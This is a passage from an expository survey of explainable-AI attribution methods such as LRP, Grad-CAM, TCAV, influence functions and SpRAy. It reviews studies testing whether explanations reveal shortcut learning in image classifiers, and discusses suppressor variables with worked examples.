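| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline with neither | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| The same, baseline with a marker only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, baseline with a shadow only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LIME, weight halves with each removal | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

The choice of pieces also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches cannot explain that prediction, because the tone is a property of the whole image. Noise across a whole diffraction image, like the noise one of the titanium-alloy networks used, could be hard for LIME to express for the same reason.

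### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

These two methods use the inside of a neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each neuron divides its relevance *R*ⱼ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions *z*ᵢⱼ:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ) *R*ⱼ.

If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevance 6 and 2. The total stays the same at each layer, so the pixels' relevance scores add up to the network's output. Each pixel's score is the part of that output that traces back to it through the network's calculations.

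Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different LRP attributions, because the result depends on how each network is built. By the earlier definition of reliance, both networks rely on the same features and should get the same explanation. LRP's dependence on how a network is built also means that the X-ray formula has no LRP attribution until someone decides how to build it out of neurons.

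Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in the paper *Grad-CAM*, is for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector *k* in the last such layer produces a grid *A*ᵏ that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives the detector a weight αₖ, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to the grid, averaged over all its cells. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

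map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ).

The bright parts of the map contain patterns associated with a higher score for the class. The map is coarse. In VGG, a widely used network, the grid is 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A bright cell at the edge of a lung might be due to the tissue or to a small marker beside it. Setting negative values to zero also hides regions that count against the class.

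### Permutation importance and counterfactuals

Permutation importance is calculated over a whole data set instead of for one prediction. It measures how much the model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the patients. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, 2018) describes such measures as a feature's contribution to a model's accuracy.

Permutation importance detects a model's reliance on a feature only in data where that feature also predicts the outcome. For the marker-only model at the first hospital, shuffling the marker lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%, while shuffling the shadow changes nothing, which is a clear sign of a shortcut. At the second hospital, where the marker is unrelated to disease, accuracy is 50% before and after the marker is shuffled. The marker's importance there is zero, although the model still relies only on the marker.

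Fisher mainly proposes reporting the range of a feature's importance over all models that predict about equally well (the Rashomon set). If the shadow and the marker were each right for 90% of patients, the marker's importance would range from zero for a model that uses only the shadow to 40 percentage points for one that uses only the marker. When the range is this wide, a model's accuracy is not enough to tell which cue it uses.

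A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an input *z* that makes

λ(*f*(*z*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *z*)

as small as possible. Here *y* is the output that someone would like to see instead, *d* is the distance from the original input, and a larger λ forces the output closer to *y*.

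Suppose the first hospital flags every image that scores above 2.5 under the two-feature formula. Erasing the marker lowers the score from 3 to 2 and removes the flag, so the image without the marker is a counterfactual that exposes the shortcut. If the hospital flagged every image above 1.5, erasing the marker would no longer change the decision. A counterfactual would then have to weaken the shadow and might not involve the marker, even though the marker still adds a point to the score. With real images, a change too small for people to see can flip a network's decision, so researchers usually have to restrict the search for counterfactuals to realistic changes.

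### Concepts and training examples

Many questions that people have about a model are hard to express in terms of pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which let people ask about a concept such as "striped" instead. The user collects examples of the concept (about 30 images can be enough) and a set of random images, and runs both through the network. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using their activations at one layer, which are the numbers that the layer's neurons produce. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets.

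For each zebra photograph, Kim and colleagues calculate how the zebra score *h* changes when the activations *a* move slightly in that direction:

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.

The final score, called TCAV, is the fraction of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of the photographs. TCAV uses only the sign of *S*, so it does not measure how much the zebra score rises.

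Even a meaningless set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Most attribution methods lack this safeguard. However, the procedure can test only concepts that someone has thought of.

Other methods trace a prediction to the training examples behind it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate what would happen if the model had trained with slightly more weight on one example, without actually retraining it. The influence of training example *i* on a test prediction is approximately

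∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*i*),

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's adjustable numbers and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which calculates the loss against the model's own prediction, interprets a positive score to mean that removing the example would make the model less confident. The theory assumes a simpler loss than neural networks have, though Koh and Liang found the approximation still useful for them.

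If the training images that most influenced the prediction for a patient all had markers, that would be a reason to suspect that the model relies on the marker. But the method returns only a ranked list of images, so a person has to notice what they have in common.

### From single explanations to a survey of strategies

Most of these methods explain one prediction at a time, and looking through thousands of maps by hand is impractical. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues automated part of the work with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). SpRAy calculates an LRP map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups the ones that look alike. The gaps between successive eigenvalues from the grouping indicate how many clearly separate groups there are. A person then looks at a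 few examples from each group.

They applied it to an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and found four groups of maps for "horse". In one group the relevance was on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and in the remaining two on a source tag, a line of text that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing images. Cutting out the tag weakened the horse prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from car to horse.

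SpRAy also revealed that a neural network was identifying some aeroplanes by the borders of the image, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. The network needed square inputs, so software had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Each group consists of similar maps, so the groups don't correspond exactly to strategies. For example, the two source-tag groups differed only in that one contained upright pictures and the other wide ones, with the tag in a different place. A shortcut that affected every image in the same way might not form a separate group.

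### A limit on what attributions can show

A user still has to draw a conclusion from the numbers, such as "the model relies on this feature". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that such conclusions can be no better than random guesses when the method is both complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich family of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

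A simplified case with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows why. Model A always outputs 0, and model B outputs *x*(1 − *x*). Both output 0 at the baseline and at the input, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 0 in both. But A ignores the feature, while B's output rises from 0 to 0.09 if *x* drops from 1 to 0.9.

Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat the two models alike. If it outputs "this model relies on the feature" with probability *p*, it is right about B with probability *p* and right about A with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, the same as for guessing without the attribution. Linearity extends the problem to larger models. Because B's attribution is zero, adding B to any other model changes how that model responds to the feature without changing its attributions. The theorem needs its last assumption because the family must be rich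 enough to contain the model with B added.

The theorem is about the worst case. It does not show that attributions mislead for most networks that people actually train, and few of those may resemble B. How often attributions fail in practice is a matter for experiments. The theorem also leaves several kinds of inference possible:

- **Simple models.** If a model is known to be linear, the attribution βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) reveals the coefficient whenever the feature differs from its mean.
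- **Plain gradients.** They are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. At *x* = 1 the gradient is 0 for A and −1 for B, which correctly separates the two. It describes only very small changes, however.
- **Direct queries.** Someone who can state exactly what they want to know can run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this, and show that repeated evaluations of the model can do better than many complicated attribution methods. To learn whether a model relies on a marker, one could score the same images with and without it.

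No direct rebuttal of the theorem seems to have gained much attention, and later work has mostly looked for ways to work within such limits. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on assumptions and that researchers should publish those assumptions with the result. Their checklist includes how the method defines a missing feature and which baseline it uses, the two choices that changed the answers most in the X-ray example.

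*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, for strongly correlated features. Equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, so no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. The paper suggests averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when neither feature consistently ranks higher. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which features a training procedure tends to use. But a hospital uses one particular model, and if that model relies on the marker, an average over 25 others could hide it.

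## Do explanations reveal wrong patterns that test scores hide?

Researchers have used two approaches to study how well explanations find shortcuts in practice. Some have applied explanations to an ordinary model and looked for a shortcut that nobody had noticed. Others have run planted-pattern tests, in which they build a known shortcut into the training data and check whether an explanation method finds it. The first approach has had some impressive successes, but the results of planted-pattern tests have mostly been discouraging.

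### Shortcuts that nobody had noticed

The best-known success is Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery that a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of their horse photographs. As part of their evidence, they compared this classifier, an older type, with a neural network that they had fine-tuned on the same photographs. Both models recognised horses with high accuracy. But for the same tagged photograph, the older classifier's LRP map was concentrated on the tag in the lower left corner, while the network's map marked the horse and its rider. Cutting out the tag confirmed both maps, because it weakened the older classifier's horse prediction but hardly changed the network's.

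They also studied a network that had learned to play a pinball video game and scored better than people. After long training, its relevance maps focused on a few scoring switches and largely ignored the flippers, the levers that players use to hit the ball. When the researchers watched the games that had produced these maps, they saw the network move the ball close to a switch and nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. On a real table, a few strong shoves would end the turn. This is a shortcut if the task is to play pinball, but not if it is to score points in this program. The maps helped the researchers choose which games to watch, although someone might have noticed the trick just by watching the network play.

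Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that accurately detected the disease from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed on X-rays from new hospitals. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the three researchers combined explanation methods with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

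DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way researchers had collected the training data, which they thought was almost ideal for teaching shortcuts. For example, if the positive and negative images come from different places, any difference between the places predicts the diagnosis. They also argued that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a model uses real signs of disease. The earlier example of two hospitals that X-ray their sickest patients on the same type of scanner illustrates this.

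The COVID-19 models' failures in new hospitals were a sign of a problem, and the explanations helped identify it. A map that looks right is weaker evidence that a model has no problem. *Impact of Lung Segmentation* describes another COVID-19 study, by Bassi and Attux, in which LRP maps marked the areas that radiologists consider important, but the researchers still found signs of bias in the data.

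It's also hard to estimate a success rate from cases like these. Researchers publish them because they found something. Nobody knows how many shortcuts the same methods missed or how often a map pointed to a shortcut that wasn't there.

### Artefacts that the user does not know about

Planted-pattern tests can measure both kinds of error. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed such a test around an engineer who receives a trained model without knowing what might be wrong with it. They used data sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In each, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

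They needed to determine, without using explanations, which models relied on the artefact, so they added it to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the artefact's class. A model counted as spurious if more than 85% switched. It counted as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and every class.

They then compared the explanations of spurious and normal models. For attribution, they used four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. They measured the visual similarity between maps on a scale where identical maps score 1 and random ones score close to 0. The table gives the range over the four methods for images with a hospital tag. The reference is an ideal map that marks only the tag.

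| Similarity to a map that marks only the tag | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious models, which rely on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal models, which ignore it | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when a model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the maps were almost the same in both cases. With plain gradients, the maps for normal models were slightly closer to the ideal (0.76) than those for spurious models (0.71). Anyone who trusted these maps would have wrongly concluded that a normal model used the tag.

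All four attribution methods did poorly on the blurred background, even on images that contained it. They also didn't help the researchers detect tags or stripes when they looked only at images without them, because a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. This matters less when the artefact is common. Among 20 randomly chosen horse photographs from the 2019 study, about four would have the source tag, so someone looking through the maps would probably come across it, though they would probably miss a tag that appeared on one photograph in a thousand.

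The other two kinds of explanation had similar problems. TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses, exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not distinguish the scores of spurious models from those of normal ones. TCAV did not raise false alarms about normal models.

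Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction, did better on the blur. When the test image contained any of the three kinds of artefact, more of the top-ranked training images for a spurious model contained it too. But the user had to choose a test image with the artefact and know what to look for in the ranked images. The researchers also gave explanations to 200 people. Only the group that used TCAV and knew about the possible artefacts in advance tended to reject the spurious model.

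### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They tested the three measures that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed on artificial maps of pure noise. The noise maps scored at least 0.965 on every measure, almost the same as artificial maps that marked the planted artefact perfectly.

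As an alternative, they trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the model relied on an artefact. They used images of simple computer-drawn shapes and added a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole image. For each artefact they trained 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and 0.5 is chance level.

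| Type of explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify spurious models at least 98% of the time from maps of images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to its class. People could see nothing unusual in these maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about spurious correlations, but in a form that people can't perceive.

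This is a good reply to the claim that the explanations are uninformative, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as having or not having one particular artefact. An engineer with one suspicious model has no such collection, and would have to know the artefact to create one.

The classifier may also be detecting something other than reliance on the artefact. On images that had neither the artefact nor its class, it did no better than chance with artificial maps that marked the artefact perfectly, because an ideal explanation of such an image is the same for both kinds of model. It did better than chance with the real maps, so they probably contain other traces of training on altered images.

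### The watermark experiment

The false alarms in the 2022 tests suggest that a map may mark a tag simply because the tag is there. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Feature salience*, with the horse photographs in mind.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data set. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The last version had no watermarks. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points for each split, and tested every network on all three versions. These are the average AUROC scores:

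| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded models scored best on data like their training data and worst on balanced data, so they had clearly learned to use the watermark. Their performance fell less on photographs without watermarks, because no watermark could raise a cat's score above a dog's.

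Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods to both. These were integrated gradients, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, which passes a network's output backwards through its layers and keeps only the positive signals. For each resulting attribution map, they divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 2 means the average pixel in that area received twice as much attribution as the average pixel in the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used the same kind of ratio to track how much a game-playing network relied on the ball and the paddle.

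If attributions show what a model has learned, the ratio should be high for the confounded models and close to 1 for the balanced ones. These are the averages for watermarked dogs:

| Method | Confounded models | Balanced models | Models trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
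| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

Without the watermark, the ratios for the same photographs were between 0.97 and 1.24. So the watermark stood out in every column, including the one for models that had never seen a watermark in training. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any model, had a ratio of 1.58 on the watermarked dogs, close to what most of the methods gave for a balanced model.

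The researchers summarised this with R², the share of the variation in the ratios that a factor accounts for. The presence or absence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while the model's training data (confounded or balanced) accounted for only 2% or 3%. The ratio was consistently a little higher for confounded models, but Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on how much a structure stands out in the image (its salience) and much less on what the model has learned.

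They found the same pattern with a cue that affects the whole image. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and made a confounded version by darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. This shortcut was stronger, with AUROC falling from 0.97 on confounded data to 0.64 on balanced data. Four of the five methods gave more attribution to lightness in brighter photographs and less in darker ones, whichever data the model had trained on. The fifth, Deconvolution, worked as a method should. It gave more attribution to lightness in both darkened and brightened photographs, but only for models that had learned the shortcut.

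### Does the horse finding survive?

The watermark experiment casts doubt on whether the LRP map was good evidence that the 2019 classifier relied on the source tag. If a map usually marks a bright tag whether or not the model uses it, a marked tag is weak evidence that the model does. The experiment does not refute the conclusion that the classifier relied on the tag, because that conclusion also rests on the tests with edited images.

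But salience alone can't explain everything that Lapuschkin and colleagues saw. The neural network's map marked the horse and rider on a photograph where the tag was just as visible, and the network did in fact ignore the tag. This comparison covers only selected photographs and two very different kinds of model, but it shows that a map can leave out a conspicuous tag. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as the 2019 study, but only on convolutional networks, so they did not test the type of classifier that had relied on the tag.

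The experiment may also make attributions look somewhat worse than they are. Clark and colleagues judge a map by whether the watermark was informative in training, but a model can rely on a feature that was not. The models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar watermark must have changed their predictions. They scored lowest on the confounded photographs, where most watermarks were on dogs, which suggests that the watermark lowered a photograph's dog score. The high ratios for these models may therefore partly reflect real reliance on the watermark. The balanced models may also have used the watermark's pixels to correct for its effect on the rest of the photograph. However, someone looking for shortcuts would still see the watermark highlighted in a model that had not learned a shortcut.

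The figure of 2% or 3% also understates the effect of training, because it comes from a pool of photographs with and without watermarks, and the large difference between those two groups inflates the total variation. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among watermarked photographs alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. So the maps contain some information about what a model learned, but too little to judge a model by one map. An engineer who calculates a ratio of 1.80 would not know that a balanced model would have given 1.64.

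The shortcut in the watermark experiment was also only partial. Answering "dog" whenever there was a watermark would be wrong for a fifth of the confounded photographs, and the models' score of 0.79 on balanced data shows that they still relied heavily on the animals. A model that depended almost entirely on the watermark might have produced a clearer difference. This objection applies less to the lightness experiment, where the shortcut did far more damage and most of the methods still failed.

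Another limitation is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution, which removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. In a confounded model the watermark should count towards "dog", while in a balanced model it should favour neither animal. Signed maps might separate the two cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives a supporting example from a classifier trained on faces whose watermarks were usually bolder when the person was smiling. In the classifier's LRP maps, a bold watermark counted for "smiling" and against "not smiling", as expected if the model used the watermark as a shortcut.

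Finally, the methods ran with default settings, and one of the most striking results may be due to a default baseline. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The photographs look the same, and the retrained models were about equally accurate. But gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it, as did integrated gradients for confounded and balanced models.

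Integrated gradients miss a black watermark when the baseline is black. Reversing the scale has much the same effect on a bright watermark, because it brings the watermark's values close to the default baseline of zero. Only someone who already knew about the watermark could choose a baseline that avoids this. Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the defaults, partly because people who don't know the right answer usually can't tune a method towards it.

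### Sorting the maps automatically

SpRAy groups the maps of a whole data set by similarity. The *Reproducibility study* tested it under harder conditions than in 2019, with small data sets and very strong shortcuts.

The study used nine versions of five data sets, most of them with only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the most extreme versions, 98% of one class had the misleading cue and 2% of the other did. Validation scores hid the problem almost completely. For example, a model trained to recognise cancer in tissue images from two hospitals scored 99% on validation data, where the colouring typical of each hospital nearly always matched the diagnosis. It scored 55% on a test set without this correlation.

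SpRAy had to identify which images contained the misleading cue. It was almost perfect on synthetic images of a small square, where the cue was the brightness of the background. It did much worse on the other data sets, and for four of the nine versions it gave no usable labels. In one version of the smiling-faces data, SpRAy labelled 30 images as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them were. This was surprising because SpRAy's original success had also involved a mark on photographs, though here every face had a watermark, only its boldness varied, and each rare group had just 10 images.

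Even the good results needed a lot of human help. Automatic grouping almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers plotted the maps as points and drew the groups by hand. They also had to try many settings, and they doubt that someone who did not already know about the cue could have reproduced their results. Maps that looked clear to people did not necessarily lead to good groups, and poor-looking maps of the synthetic squares often led to excellent ones. Like the results of Cardozo and colleagues, this suggests that a map's appearance is a poor guide to how much information it contains.

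SpRAy sometimes found a different cue from the one the researchers had planted. In the tissue images it picked out a few with a black bar across them, and in photographs of blond and dark-haired people it grouped the maps by background colour instead of gender. The black bars appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so they could have been a real shortcut, but attributions tend to mark such conspicuous structures anyway. The study had no labels for these cues and did not test whether the models relied on them.

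Counterfactuals gave the most encouraging results. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, an image generator makes small, realistic changes to each training image until the model's answer flips. A teacher then decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If the model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became bolder, the teacher rejects the new label, and the method adds the altered image to the training data as "not smiling".

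This raised average accuracy across the four groups from 51% to 80% in one version of the smiling-faces data and from 51% to 95% in one version of the squares. The method was the best of five correction methods on six of the nine data set versions, and it didn't need anyone to label the images that contained the cue. The test images were new and lacked the planted correlation, so the improvement is good evidence that the counterfactuals had identified features the model used.

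The method does not always work. On one version of the tissue images, average accuracy stayed at 75% while accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. The teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. In practice, a human expert would have to take its place, since anyone who already had such a network could use it directly.

### When does detection work?

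Explanations have most reliably found visible shortcuts in a particular part of the image, such as a source tag, a hospital tag or a stripe. Blurring, changes in brightness and a watermark that varied only in boldness were harder to detect.

Cues that affect a whole image can be easier to find by testing the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested COVID-19 X-rays with detectors that each respond to one suspected cue. If a detector for image sharpness can separate positive from negative X-rays, a model could use sharpness as a shortcut. The study found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method shows which shortcuts a model could exploit, but not whether a particular model does.

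Such a test starts with a suspicion about what the model has learned, and explanations also work much better with one. A user who suspects that the model relies on a hospital tag can choose images that contain the tag, calculate attributions for the class it is associated with, or test it as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues recommend all three. Without a suspicion, the user will find the artefact only if it appears in the images they look at and they recognise it as a problem.

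A control model makes a map much easier to interpret. The two maps of the same horse photograph were informative because they differed, and the same was true of the attention maps of the two titanium-alloy networks. If the engineer in the watermark experiment had compared a confounded model with a balanced one, the two maps would have looked almost the same, a good reason not to draw conclusions from either.

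However, training a balanced control requires knowing about the watermark and having images in which it is unrelated to the answer. Someone who has those images can test the original model on them, and the fall in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 exposes the shortcut without any explanation. Explanations are therefore most useful earlier, for suggesting what to test. False alarms are tolerable at that stage if they are easy to check, for instance by pasting a tag onto a few photographs. Missed shortcuts are a bigger problem, because nobody has a reason to run the test if the map marks nothing suspicious.

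## Does a highlighted feature have to carry information about the target?

Many of the false alarms in the watermark experiment came from marks that simply stood out in the picture. A different kind of false alarm can occur even when an attribution describes the model correctly. A model can improve its predictions by using a feature that has no association with the target to remove noise from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

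### Blood pressure and age

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose normal pressure is 120 at age 30 and 140 at age 70, and the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 then points to disease in a 30-year-old but is normal for a 70-year-old.

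Age alone predicts nothing here, because the disease is equally common at all ages. But a model that is given a patient's age can subtract the normal pressure for that age, which makes the reading much more useful. For the same reading, it will give an older patient a lower risk. An attribution will therefore show old age as evidence against the disease, and a doctor could easily but wrongly conclude that old people get it less often.

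### Example A: a useless feature that improves accuracy

Haufe and colleagues use a simple mathematical example to make the problem precise. The target *Y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

*X*₁ = *Y* + *H*₁ and *X*₂ = *H*₂.

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. *X*₂ contains only noise, so a model that uses *X*₂ alone is right half the time.

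A model that uses only *X*₁ should predict 1 when *X*₁ is positive and −1 otherwise. It is right unless the noise pushes *X*₁ across zero. If Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, the accuracy is

Φ(1/√0.8) = Φ(1.12) ≈ 87%.

*X*₂ can improve on this because it reveals something about the noise in *X*₁. The covariance of the two noises is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 = 0.506, so the best linear estimate of *H*₁ is (0.506/0.5)*X*₂, or about 1.01*X*₂. Subtracting it gives

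*X*₁ − 1.01*X*₂ = *Y* + (*H*₁ − 1.01*H*₂).

The noise that remains has variance 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, and the accuracy rises to

Φ(1/√0.288) = Φ(1.86) ≈ 97%.

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, so we can scale them so that their squares add up to 1. The weights are then 0.70 for *X*₁ and −0.71 for *X*₂. The useless feature has a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the informative one.

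Looking only at the features with the largest weights wouldn't solve the problem. If the variance of *X*₂ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, with the same correlation, the best weight for *X*₂ would be 2.3 times as large as the weight for *X*₁, and the accuracy would still be 97%.

### Example B: a weight that makes the output independent of a feature

In the other example, *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂, where *X*₂ is again independent of *Y*. The best model adds the two features, each with a weight of 1, and recovers *Y* exactly. Its output is therefore statistically independent of *X*₂, even though *X*₂ has a non-zero weight.

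Haufe and colleagues argue that examples like this call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If something in the world raises *X*₂ by 1, it also lowers *X*₁ by 1, and the output stays the same. But if someone edits only the recorded value of *X*₂, the output changes. By the earlier definition of reliance, the model therefore relies on *X*₂, and this reliance keeps real-world changes in *X*₂ from affecting the output.

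### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues say that an attribution method has the statistical association property (SAP) if it marks a feature as important only when the feature is associated with the target. In symbols, where *e*ⱼ is the score of feature *X*ⱼ,

*e*ⱼ indicates importance ⇒ *X*ⱼ is not independent of *Y*.

They list popular methods that violate the SAP, including all those in the table below. The list is based largely on *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), which analyses Example A algebraically. Two of the methods in the table have not been described yet. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. Pixel flipping removes features and measures how much worse the model performs, and researchers often use it to check whether other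 explanations are faithful.

The table applies the methods to Example A. For methods that explain a single prediction, it uses the case *X*₁ = −0.4 and *X*₂ = −1.2. *X*₁ alone would suggest that *Y* is −1, but *X*₂ indicates strongly negative noise. Correcting for this noise gives −0.4 + 1.21 = 0.81, so the model predicts 1.

| Method | *X*₁ (informative) | *X*₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or slope of a partial dependence plot | 0.70 | −0.71 |
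| LRP, integrated gradients (zero baseline), or SHAP with independent filling | −0.28 | 0.85 |
| SHAP with conditional filling | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual: smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Permutation importance: accuracy lost by shuffling | 47 points | 16 points |
| Pixel flipping: accuracy lost by setting the weight to zero | 47 points | 10 points |

LIME is also on the list, and its coefficients here are roughly proportional to the gradient. Both ways of filling in missing features, independently and conditionally, give the suppressor more credit than the informative feature. Conditional filling does so because *X*₂ doesn't change the expected output on its own but does once *X*₁ is known.

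These results concern one small linear problem, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that permutation importance, SHAP, LRP and several other methods also failed to reject suppressors in a larger simulation. It adds that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Why simple models have the same problem

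The best model in Example A consists of only two numbers, but a reader who takes a non-zero weight as a sign of association will still be wrong about *X*₂. Some researchers recommend replacing attribution methods with models that people can read directly, such as linear models and small decision trees, but this doesn't rule out the mistake.

The meaning of a weight depends on the data. If the two features had independent noise, a weight of −0.71 on *X*₂ would mean that high values of *X*₂ are evidence for *Y* = −1. In Example A, the same weight only cancels noise. Someone who sees only the weights can't distinguish the two cases. A model with few non-zero weights leaves fewer features to investigate, but any of them could be a suppressor.

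*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. A feature's curve may not be flat only because the feature corrects for another one, so the curve doesn't show that the feature itself carries information about the target. Clark and colleagues found that a model predicting deaths from hospital records used one feature that was uninformative by itself, and used another that was somewhat informative, but in the opposite direction. A third feature predicted death by itself, but the model did not use it alongside the others.

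### The argument against diagnosis and discovery

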